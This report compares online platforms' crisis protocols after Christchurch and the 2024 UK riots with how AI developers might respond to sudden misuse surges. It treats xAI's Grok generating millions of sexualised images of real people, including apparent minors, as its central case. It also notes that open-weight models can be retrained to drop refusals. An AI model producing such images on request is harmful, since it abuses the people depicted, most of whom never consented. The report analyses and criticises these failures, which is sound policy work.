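# Platform crisis protocols as a model for AI developers' response to sudden misuse

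## How platform crisis protocols began

A crisis protocol is a procedure, agreed in advance, that changes how a company or group of companies works during an emergency. Facebook, YouTube and other large online platforms keep such protocols for the hours after a terrorist attack or an outbreak of political violence, when harmful posts can arrive faster than ordinary moderation can handle them. A protocol usually specifies who can declare an emergency, which restrictions staff may impose, whom they tell outside the company, and when the normal rules return.

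Many people can start misusing a released AI model at once, and the developer's routine enforcement may not keep up. Platforms have dealt with similar emergencies for years, and much of their practice dates from the 2019 Christchurch attack in New Zealand.

### The Christchurch attack as an operational failure

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked the Al Noor and Linwood mosques in Christchurch and killed 51 people. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, he emailed his manifesto to the prime minister's office and about 70 media outlets. He had also promised users of 8chan, a message board popular with the far right, that he would film the attack, and he started broadcasting on Facebook Live as he got into his car.

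The broadcast lasted 17 minutes. Facebook's deputy general counsel, Sonderby (2019), reported in *Update on New Zealand* that the video had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 in all before the company removed it. Facebook took it down within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand Police. By Facebook's account, the first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, 12 minutes after it had ended. But Jared Holt, a reporter for the monitoring site Right Wing Watch, said he had reported the stream while it was still running, according to Business Insider. If he is right, Facebook had a warning in time and missed it.

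Software did not catch the broadcast either. Rosen, Facebook's head of product management, explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the company's automatic detection had to learn from many thousands of examples, and footage of this kind is rare. It also resembles the many video games that people stream. If a classifier (a program that scores content for likely harm) flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers would have so many false alarms to check that they might miss the one real shooting.

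Facebook's reporting system also failed to prioritize the first user reports of the Christchurch video. Facebook moved reports about live videos to the front of the queue because someone might still be able to send help. In 2018 it extended that priority to videos that had just ended, but only when the user gave suicide as the reason for reporting. The first people to report the Christchurch video gave other reasons.

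Before anyone alerted Facebook to the video, an 8chan user had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, and Rosen believed that the wider spread started there. Many later copies carried the same traces, such as a bookmarks toolbar visible in a screen recording. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, an average of 17 a second. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload, before anyone could see them, and removed the other 300,000 or so after they had been posted.

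Platforms block banned videos at upload using hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files. A company that holds the hash of a banned video can recognise copies as they arrive, but a copy can change enough to stop matching. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the attack video. Some came from a core of users who kept re-editing it to defeat detection. Many others came from people who weren't trying to evade detection, but had filmed a television with a phone, recorded their computer screen, or re-cut the clip to draw traffic to a website. Facebook's engineers resorted to an experimental tool that compared soundtracks instead of pictures. The company also tightened its rules for this video, banning it even when users shared it to condemn the attack or as part of a news report.

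All these numbers come from Facebook and cover only what it caught. Facebook did not estimate in either of its two posts how many copies it missed. The company later put its total removals of attack-related material at 4.5 million items, but Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported that copies were still on Facebook a year afterwards.

YouTube had to deal with copies from the start. *Written Testimony of Derek Slater* (Slater, 2019), which Google submitted to a committee of the US Congress, explains that software normally flags an upload that resembles banned material, a person checks it, and the system hashes it if that person removes it. After Christchurch, tens of thousands of copies were uploaded, at a rate of up to one per second. The Independent reported that senior executives, known inside YouTube as "incident commanders", worked through the night and kept falling behind.

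They then took steps that YouTube had not taken before. The site rejected clips of the attack automatically, before anyone checked whether an upload was news, so it could reject a broadcaster's report with a few seconds of footage as well as a fan's tribute. YouTube also suspended the option to sort or filter searches by upload date and steered searches about the attack towards established news outlets, according to 1News' *YouTube saw 'tens of thousands' of Christchurch attack videos uploaded* (2019). It closed hundreds of accounts created to promote or glorify the gunman. Slater told the committee that Google was "now reexamining our crisis protocols". Google therefore already had crisis protocols in March 2019, but its staff still had to improvise the most important measures.

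### What governments and companies built afterwards

Two months later, on 15 May 2019, New Zealand and France founded the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and online companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Governments and companies promised to develop ways of responding quickly and together after an attack, but said only that this "may require the development of a shared crisis protocol". A group of companies went further in a joint pledge, which appears in Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content*, and committed to creating such a protocol, with incident management teams to run it. By May 2024, 56 governments and 19 online service providers supported the Call. Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* records that its coordination passed that year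 to the Christchurch Call Foundation, a new non-governmental organisation in Wellington.

The companies did the practical work through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had set up in 2017. Its first protocol, the Content Incident Protocol, covered only cases where an attacker or accomplice films a killing and the footage spreads online. GIFCT's Operating Board decided whether to activate it, and member companies then received hashes of the footage so that each could search its own service. GIFCT's *Our Work Continues* (2019) describes the early months. Members rehearsed the procedure with Europol, the European Union's police agency, and with the New Zealand government. GIFCT first activated the protocol for a real attack on 9 October 2019, after a gunman in Halle, Germany, filmed his attack, and it shared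 hashes for 36 visually distinct videos. By December GIFCT had begun its assessment process more than 35 times but had activated the protocol only once.

GIFCT became an independent non-profit organisation in the same period. In 2025 it replaced the Content Incident Protocol with a broader scheme that also covers attackers who leave a trail online but no video. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes the new scheme. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade has counted three crisis protocols created since the attack: GIFCT's, a European one, and one under the Christchurch Call.

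Meta's protocol began differently, with a recommendation from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its content decisions. In January 2021 the company, then called Facebook, suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol and referred the decision to the board. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension but called its open-ended form an "indeterminate and standardless penalty". It also recommended that the company develop and publish a policy for crises in which its regular processes would not prevent imminent harm. Meta's *Case on former President Trump’s suspension from Facebook* (2023) lists the board's recommendations with the company's replies.

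The result was the Crisis Policy Protocol, which Meta's policy staff approved in January 2022 and the company announced that August. It has criteria for recognising a crisis and indicators of its severity, which staff use to choose temporary policy changes in proportion to the risk (Meta, 2022). A team within Content Policy, the department that writes Meta's rules on posts, is responsible for it. The protocol can cover a war or a disputed election as well as a filmed shooting, so it leaves far more to judgement than GIFCT's first protocol did. It is also harder for outsiders to examine. The board had asked for a published policy, but Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023) is a few paragraphs about a framework that the company calls internal.

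### The sequence of a crisis response

GIFCT and Meta divide the work differently, but a full response to this kind of emergency has seven steps. The response to the Christchurch attack illustrates nearly all of them, although several failed.

1. Detect. Staff or software notice a misuse surge: a rapid rise in harmful use of a service, well above its usual level and faster than routine enforcement can handle. At Facebook the classifiers missed the broadcast and the user reports came late.
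2. Activate. Someone with the authority to do so formally switches the protocol on, because a trigger (a condition that permits or requires this) has occurred. Facebook did something close to it when it designated the shootings a terrorist attack, which made any praise or support for them a violation of its rules.
3. Escalate. Staff pass the case to people with more authority or expertise, inside the company or outside it. YouTube's incident commanders are an example.
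4. Restrict. The company imposes emergency measures, meaning temporary restrictions or changes to the service. YouTube's suspension of search by upload date was one.
5. Coordinate. Companies exchange what they know with each other and with governments. After Christchurch, Facebook passed more than 800 visually distinct videos to other GIFCT members through a shared database.
6. Stand down. The company ends the emergency measures and returns to normal operation. Neither Facebook's two posts nor Slater's testimony gave a test for when this should happen.
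7. Review. Staff work out what went wrong and change the procedure. Rosen's post was an early, public piece of such a review, and GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* provided for a formal debriefing after every activation.

In practice, the steps do not always follow this order. GIFCT, for instance, could not activate its protocol without its Operating Board, so a case had to reach the board before anyone could declare an emergency. Staff may also restrict a service, find that the restriction fails, and escalate again, much as YouTube did overnight.

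### How people reach an AI model

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer uses to turn a request into text, an image or program code. If someone has connected the model to the right tools, it can also run commands, browse websites or send messages. The developer's options in an emergency depend mostly on who is running the file.

Most members of the public use AI models through the developer's own app or website. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so all requests and answers pass through the developer's systems. The developer can run classifiers on both and withhold answers that score as dangerous. It can also limit how many requests an account may send, close the account, or switch off a feature such as web browsing for everyone. If the fault lies in the model, the developer can restore an older version.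 Any such change to a released model, or to access to it, is a deployment correction if it is made after someone finds a danger. These corrections can quickly reach everyone who uses the app or website.

Businesses and programmers usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The developer still runs the model and can filter or refuse requests, but it knows less about the people making them. For example, a homework helper with a million pupils may use a single account, and one of those pupils may ask about explosives. The business knows which pupil asked, or could find out, but the developer may see only requests from one customer. If it cuts that customer off, the other pupils lose access too. Some businesses have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests, and others reach the model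 through a cloud company. Both arrangements make it harder to review past traffic once a danger is discovered.

The last route is through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines. The developer sees none of the requests and cannot block an answer or close an account. It can stop offering the file, but it cannot recall copies that people already hold, and a user with modest skill can retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, however, and these companies may be able to intervene because they can monitor and filter their own traffic much as a developer can.

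AI developers already have some contact with the platforms' arrangements. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, joined GIFCT in 2025. But GIFCT's procedure begins with an attack in the physical world and helps members find what the attacker has put online, so a rise in requests for malware would not trigger it.

AI developers also face a different task. After Christchurch, the platforms were looking for hundreds of altered versions of one video, and even an imperfect fingerprint stopped most of the copies that Facebook found. A model that writes a thousand fraudulent emails for a thousand people may word each one differently, which leaves no original to fingerprint, and the damage happens in inboxes that the developer never sees. But a developer that runs its own model can refuse to produce the harmful material, whereas Facebook and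 YouTube spent most of that weekend removing recordings that other people had already made. Companies designed these protocols to stop copies of existing content from spreading. Which parts of the sequence, from detection through to review, suit a model that produces harmful material or takes harmful actions on request?

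## What counts as a sudden misuse surge

In a misuse surge, the rate of misuse is far above the usual level, it grows too fast for routine enforcement, and most of the growth has a common cause. The cause may be a new feature, a trick that users have just learned from one another, or an event such as the Christchurch attack. Staff need to know the cause to decide what to switch off. No single restriction will help much if ten thousand people start misusing a service for unrelated reasons.

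Whether enforcement can keep up with growing misuse depends on the company's capacity as well as its users' behavior. Suppose reviewers normally see 100 harmful requests a day and could deal with 300. They can handle a rise to 250 by working harder, but a rise to 1,000 would leave most of the requests unaddressed. At a company with hardly any reviewers, almost any rise would have the same effect.

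### Cases that look like a surge

One user can do terrible harm without causing a surge. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July 2026 the AI company xAI sued a man who had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of adults and children. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over similar abuse. Their lawsuit describes abusers who turned one girl's yearbook and homecoming photos into illegal sexual material, according to Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. A company that finds such a user should close the account and tell the police, and it can do both without changing the service for anyone else. But the first grave case may be the start of a surge, because anyone with a photo and an image tool can copy the method. Staff should therefore also check whether others already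 have.

Chronic abuse can be as large as a surge. MrDeepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fake sexual material of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research cited in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Hosting this material was the forum's ordinary business, and a temporary restriction would only have postponed it. A surge that doesn't subside is harder to classify. If a company defines "usual" as the average of the past 30 days, a surge that lasts a month becomes the new normal and stops triggering alerts, so the baseline has to come from the period before the cause appeared.

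A surge in legitimate use can set off the same alarms. If a service's users increase tenfold and the same small share of them misuse it, harmful requests rise tenfold too. This may overwhelm reviewers, but the company probably needs more reviewers rather than restrictions on everyone. A jump in the share of requests that are harmful is therefore better evidence of a misuse surge than a jump in the number of harmful requests. But the share can be hard to measure, because an adult who asks for a picture of himself in a bikini and someone who asks for one of a classmate may type nearly the same words. The company can't tell these requests apart without knowing who is in the photo and whether that person agreed.

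### The Grok images

The largest AI case so far began on X (formerly Twitter), which xAI then owned. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had a public account there. Users could ask it to alter a photo, and it posted the result publicly.

Fifteen campaign groups had seen the danger months earlier and asked for an investigation of xAI's image tool on 15 August 2025, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). The tool was then part of a separate app.

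On 24 December Musk announced that people could edit images with Grok on X, which they could do without the original poster's permission or knowledge. A timeline by Dupré (2026), in *Live Coverage*, dates the first signs of trouble earlier, to between 20 and 22 December, when more users found they could get Grok to make clothing transparent. Requests to undress women and girls took off between 28 and 31 December. On the 31st Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it.

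Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts. In the nine days from 31 December, it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. Conger and colleagues obtained these counts from an analytics company for the New York Times. The counts include harmless images, and the earlier period includes the first days of the trend.

The company's first reactions were slow and contradictory. Musk answered with a laughing emoji on 2 January, the day India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing. On 3 January he wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from Grok's account mentioned "lapses in safeguards" and urgent repairs. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers were doing,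 however. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history and did not mention the images.

X limited image requests to some of its paying users on 9 January (8 January in the New York Times's account). The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still make images that undressed people, and so could anyone who used Grok's website. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reported that Virginia later argued in court that the limit "simply made that generation profitable". Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January.

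On 14 January X announced a technical block to stop all users of the Grok account, including subscribers, from editing images of real people to show them in bikinis and other revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that X also said it would stop Grok on X from generating pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear where such pictures are illegal. Afterwards Grok mostly stopped fulfilling requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the separate app and website went on generating sexual images in private. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok still hosted such material, and by then the surge on X had become chronic abuse.

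### How many images there were

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January and classified them with the help of AI. An image counted as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%, and applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images to estimate that Grok had produced 3,002,712 of them. It found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to an estimated 23,338.

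The second figure is much less certain than the first because it is based on so few images. By chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, while the 3.0 million could be off by only about 30,000 either way. Neither range accounts for classification mistakes, such as the software or a reviewer taking a young-looking adult for a child.

Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish who had consented. Some of the 3.0 million pictures may show people who asked for them, people who do not exist, or people already wearing swimwear in the original. Later accounts have dropped this caveat. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* calls all of the roughly 3 million images non-consensual,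 although nobody has shown that they were.

The New York Times estimated a lower total of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Its reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women and the other classified those images as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection. The reporters found that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, and applied that share to the 4.4 million images Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January. They called the estimate conservative. It covers fewer days than CCDH's and leaves out men and children, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. By either estimate, sexualised images were a very large part of what Grok posted. The researcher Genevieve Oh put the share at 85% in early January, according to TechSpot.

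### What each day of delay cost

Output started slowly. CCDH's total for all 11 days is about 4.6 million images of every kind, and the New York Times counted more than 4.4 million in the last nine, which leaves roughly 0.2 million or less for 29 and 30 December together. The simplest estimate of what an earlier stop would have prevented assumes even output. It multiplies the average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day (3.0 million over 11 days) by the days remaining. The last column of the table is adjusted for the slow start and assumes that the sexualised share was the same throughout.

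| Editing switched off at the end of | Date | Sexualised images prevented, at an even rate | Prevented, with a slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 30 December | 2.5 million | 2.9 million |
| Day 5 | 2 January | 1.6 million | 1.9 million |
| Day 11 | 8 January | none | none |

So the average understates the value of acting in the first two days and may overstate the value of acting on day 5. On 5 and 6 January, Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or some 160,000 a day, well below the average. She may have counted more narrowly than CCDH did, or the surge may have peaked around New Year, in which case a stop on 2 January would have come after much of the damage. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, but a company could check when a surge peaked using the hourly figures for its own service.

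These are upper limits because they assume a complete stop. Some users would have moved to Grok's app or another tool, though they would have lost the public audience that X gave them. The harm also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of images. The first fake picture of a woman that her colleagues see probably hurts her more than the fortieth, and switching off the feature doesn't remove pictures already posted.

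Stopping on day 2 would have meant acting before Musk's posts and before most governments had noticed anything. Staff would have had less evidence than they did later, but if about 65% of the images from those first two days were sexualised, Grok had already produced around 100,000 sexualised images.

### What governments did

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days. The Philippines blocked it in mid-January and lifted the ban on January 21, after xAI agreed to change the tool for the local market, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

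Investigations have taken far longer. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by the 9th and opened a formal case on the 12th. According to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026), the Online Safety Act restricts what Ofcom can do about images that a standalone chatbot creates. Ofcom therefore excluded xAI and focused on whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on the social network. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists possible fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but no findings yet.

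The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a risk in any of them. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item".

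French prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms when the deepfakes appeared, and they added them to the case. They summoned Musk for an interview in April, but he did not come. Less than three weeks later, they opened an investigation on charges that include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X over child abuse content*.

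American states first wrote to xAI. California ordered the company to stop, and 35 state attorneys general sent a letter in January. According to the Washington State Attorney General's summary, they accepted that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the volume but demanded proof that the measures would last. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Both cases were unresolved in December, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

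Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has also banned AI systems whose purpose is to make such images. The ban extends to systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against this use (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*), so a developer can break the law before anyone misuses its product.

### A surge, or a product working as designed?

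The attorneys general called Grok's ability to make these images "a feature, not a bug", and a good deal of evidence supports them. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that xAI had embraced sexual material to attract users and had ignored warnings from its own staff. It also found that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Virginia's complaint quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. French prosecutors suspect that someone may have orchestrated the whole controversy to raise the value of Musk's companies, a much stronger allegation that they have not proved.

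The company blames "bad actors" who found ways around its protections, and says that it acted promptly to tighten them. Its stated rules forbade explicit images of real people without their consent, and on 14 January Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults, but not of real ones. Quite possibly nobody at xAI wanted pictures of undressed children. But the claim that it acted promptly is hard to accept, because the limit to paying users came 16 days after Musk announced the feature, the general block came after 21 days, and xAI could have switched off image editing on any of those days.

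By the three tests this was a misuse surge. The rate was far above the baseline, the company's enforcement did not keep up, and the new feature and Musk's promotion of it were the obvious causes of the growth. It counts as a surge even if the company designed the product to allow such images, but the remedy is then different. Emergency measures make sense when normal operation is safe enough to return to. If a product makes sexualised pictures of strangers whenever someone asks, its normal operation is unsafe, and the developer has to change the product permanently.

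The case also shows that the platforms' protocols depend on a company wanting to stop the misuse. After Christchurch, Facebook and YouTube wanted the footage gone but couldn't remove it quickly enough. xAI had the means to act quickly, but for two weeks it did not fully use them. A crisis protocol can specify who may switch off a feature and save staff hours of argument, but it can't make a company willing to do it, especially during a week of record traffic.

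Pressure on an operator like that has to come from outside. X limited access to paying users around Ofcom's deadline and introduced the general block a few days after the Indonesian and Malaysian bans. The timing proves little, since X was under pressure from many directions that week. The Philippine case is clearer because the government lifted its ban in exchange for changes to the tool. But national blocks cut off every user in the country, including those who have done nothing wrong, and a government can impose one only after the harm has become visible from outside the company.

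## When a crisis is declared: signals and activation criteria

A company that wants to act before a misuse surge is visible from outside has to declare the emergency itself, while the evidence is still thin and senior staff may be hoping the problem will pass. Crisis protocols list the signals staff should look for at this stage, but only some require anyone to act on them.

### Signals and triggers

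A signal is an observation that suggests a crisis may be happening, such as a doubling of user reports or a call from the police. A trigger is a condition in the protocol that defines when signals permit or require activation. Staff must activate the protocol when a sufficient trigger is met, but when a discretionary trigger is met, they may activate it or decide to wait based on everything else they know.

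A protocol that tells staff to "consider" a rise in reports of incitement has a discretionary trigger. The trigger would be sufficient if the protocol required activation whenever reports from one country reached five times their usual daily number and the police there confirmed violence.

Sufficient triggers save time because staff don't have to agree that there is a crisis before they start work. Outsiders can also check afterwards when the condition was first met. But these triggers misfire in situations their drafters did not foresee, and people who learn the threshold can stay just below it or organise a wave of false reports to exceed it. Staff can handle unusual cases better when they have discretion, but they can always find a reason to wait when each day brings a little more information. A protocol can combine the two, with a few sufficient triggers for the clearest emergencies and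 discretion for the rest.

In *Crisis response protocol* (2026), the British regulator Ofcom recommends that large or high-risk platforms write a protocol with their own indicators of a crisis. These can be external, such as police information, news reports or warnings from other services, or internal, such as a jump in complaints. Several campaign groups wanted a common threshold for a "significant increase" in harmful content. Ofcom refused because services differ too much in size and normal volume, but it expects each provider to know its own baseline.

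Ofcom also declined to set a deadline, though Demos, a British think tank, had suggested requiring providers to respond within eight hours. Ofcom instead wants them to deploy their crisis team "as soon as reasonably practicable" after they determine that a crisis is happening or likely. That wording doesn't limit how long they may take to decide, and in Britain's worst recent case, Meta took a week to determine that there was a crisis.

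### The UK riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls and injured ten other people at a dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England. Rumours spread online that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker, and some posts gave him a false name. The police contradicted the rumours at noon on 30 July, but riots began that day and continued until 7 August. Crowds attacked hotels and refugee centres that housed immigrants, and the violence injured more than 100 police officers.

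Meta designated the whole of the UK a Temporary High-Risk Location on 6 August, after activating its Crisis Policy Protocol. Seven of the nine days of rioting had already passed. The designation lasted until 20 August and allowed Meta to impose extra restrictions. For example, the company removed all calls to bring weapons to any place in the UK or to force entry into high-risk locations.

The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) follows three Facebook posts from that week:

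- A text post of 31 July called on people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived.
- An image from the same day, probably AI-generated, showed four Muslim men chasing a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament. One of them held a knife.
- An image of 4 August, also probably AI-generated, showed a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men. It gave a time and place for people to gather in Newcastle.

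Facebook users reported all three posts. Meta's software classified them as acceptable and then rejected the users' appeals. Nobody at Meta looked at any of them until the board took up the cases in December, four months later.

In April 2025 the board ruled that Meta should have removed all three. It also criticised Meta for activating its crisis protocol late. It thought activation would have done more good in the first hours and days, when rumours were spreading and people were using social media to organise violence. Meta had a list of conditions that could lead to activation but did not require it. The board asked Meta to add "core criteria" that, alone or in fixed combinations, would require immediate activation.

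Such criteria would almost certainly have led Meta to designate the crisis earlier. On 30 July a group threw bricks and petrol bombs at a mosque, and by the next day violence was spreading across the country. Nearly any sensible rule about mob violence would have applied by then, six days before Meta's designation.

It is less clear that Meta would have removed the posts if it had activated the protocol earlier. It did take down the call to smash mosques once a person had read it. But its policy staff examined the two images with months of hindsight and still decided to keep them up, and the board later overruled them. Early activation helps with posts that reviewers would recognise as dangerous once they saw them, but it would not have corrected Meta's way of judging images, which the board thought too formulaic. Meta also says that, before 6 August, fact-checkers rated posts with a false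 name for the attacker as false, and it reduced the posts' visibility within hours of their appearance.

In *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025), Meta promised to assess whether it was feasible to set criteria that would be sufficient to activate its crisis protocol. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation "No Further Action" and wrote that it did not expect to add criteria for immediate activation. It explained that the protocol has to balance speed with consistency and with flexibility as conditions change.

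The board had asked for core criteria "in addition to the current approach", so Meta could have kept its discretion for every case the criteria did not cover. That discretion matters because Meta deals with wars, riots and elections all over the world, and a rule that suits one may make no sense for another.

### What Meta looks at

Meta has been more open about its signals. Its operations staff use a separate Crisis Assessment Framework, which they updated in the summer of 2024, to decide when their teams need extra support. According to Meta, these decisions match those under the Crisis Policy Protocol in nearly all cases. Staff used the framework during the protests in Türkiye in March 2025 and the conflict between India and Pakistan that May. Meta named three of the internal signals that they evaluate:

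- how much reports from users or outside regulators have increased
- whether the standard detection tools are good enough to follow trends in the related content
- whether normal processes leave gaps in accurate and timely enforcement

All three concern how well Meta's ordinary moderation is working under strain, which staff may find hard to judge from inside. During the riots, users reported the three posts and software promptly closed the reports. If Meta had tracked only how quickly it dealt with reports, enforcement would have looked fine. To find this kind of failure, people have to recheck a sample of the software's decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.

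User reports also come late, since somebody has to see a post before reporting it. Meta has earlier sources of warning. On its page about assessing global risks, it lists recommendations from trusted partners, its own observation of content trends, and assessments by its intelligence teams. Trusted partners are outside organisations that can alert Meta directly, but many have told the Oversight Board that the company has become less responsive. Meta has not published a threshold for any of these three signals, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta's own rules called for staff to act on 31 July.

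### An activation that changed little

A company can declare a crisis in good time and still fail, as a video from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran shows. A Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted AI-generated footage of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The person who posted it was in the Philippines, and the video received more than 700,000 views.

The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes an AI-generated video that six users reported a total of nine times, but that Meta's software never moved up for human review. A classifier sent the video to outside fact-checkers the day it appeared, but they never reached it because Meta flags far more than they can check. Meta had already activated its crisis protocol, designating Israel in October 2023 and adding Iran at the start of the war. But the company told the board that the activation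 had not changed its automated moderation, so software assessed the video with the usual models and thresholds.

In a fairly mild ruling, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 10 March, the board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up because it was unlikely to cause imminent violence, but said Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label, which only in-house policy staff can apply. It also asked for activation to bring resources for proactive detection, so that Meta would no longer rely on outside partners to point out dangerous falsehoods.

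The sufficient criteria that the board had wanted after the riots would have made no difference here, because the protocol was already active. A rule requiring staff to activate a protocol is useful only if activation has definite consequences, such as a lower threshold for human review. Israel had also been under the protocol for 20 months when the war began, so reviewers learned nothing new from the designation and needed another trigger to mark the outbreak of a second crisis within the first.

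### GIFCT's three types of activation

GIFCT, the industry forum whose first protocol covered only filmed killings, now has a wider choice. Its members had become worried about AI-generated content around attacks and about attackers who radicalise themselves, according to a summary of the review that GIFCT conducted before it changed its rules. The scheme that GIFCT (2025) launched in September 2025 has three types of activation:

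- **Perpetrator Content Incident:** the attacker or an accomplice has produced material directly related to the attack, such as a livestream. Members can then add hashes of it to GIFCT's shared database.
- **Digital Footprint Incident:** the attacker had a significant online presence but produced no media as part of the attack.
- **Incident Advisory:** the facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end. GIFCT can move to another type once it knows more.

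GIFCT calls the types "non-hierarchical", meaning they are not levels of severity, but they need different amounts of approval. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) says that a Perpetrator Content Incident requires a formal decision by the Operating Board and, as needed, the executive director. GIFCT's definitions of the other two types mention no such decision.

GIFCT's public log, *Incident Response Activity*, lists 27 activations before the change (March 2019 to the end of August 2025) and 29 after it (September 2025 to 2 October 2026). The later 29 were made up of 14 advisories, seven Digital Footprint Incidents and eight Perpetrator Content Incidents. In the table, "attackers' own material" combines the old Content Incident Protocol and Content Incident with the new Perpetrator Content Incident.

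| | March 2019 to August 2025 | September 2025 to 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 27 | 29 |
| Per year | about 4 | about 27 |
| For attackers' own material | 12 | 8 |
| Per year | about 2 | about 7 |
| In the United States | 14 | 5 |
| Elsewhere | 13 | 24 |

GIFCT activates its crisis protocol more than six times as often as it used to. This could be because there are more attacks, because GIFCT notices more of them, or because it has lowered its threshold for activation.

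A lower threshold explains a good part of the increase in activations. Nearly half of the recent activations are advisories, a type that GIFCT created for events that did not suit its older procedures. GIFCT also now activates for a larger share of the events it hears about. In 2025 its members shared awareness of 113 incidents of offline violence, and it activated 14 times, or about once for every eight incidents. GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2025) counted communications about more than 175 events, and the log lists only three activations for that year. The 2023 figure also includes purely online developments, so the shares aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

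GIFCT probably also notices more events. Before September 2025, more than half of its activations were for events in the United States. Since then, the share has fallen to about a sixth. There were activations for events in 17 countries in those 13 months, up from 12 in the previous six and a half years. Activations outside the United States became about eleven times as frequent, and attacks are unlikely to have increased that much. GIFCT also gained seven members in 2025, including TikTok, Snap and Roblox, so more companies were looking for attackers' material and had a reason to ask for help with it.

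An increase in attacks may still explain part of the rise. Activations for attackers' own material rose almost fourfold, even though this category is the closest to the old ones and its activations still need the board's approval. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a jump that large would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. But a larger membership could also have found more livestreams, and the board may interpret the new definition more broadly than the old one.

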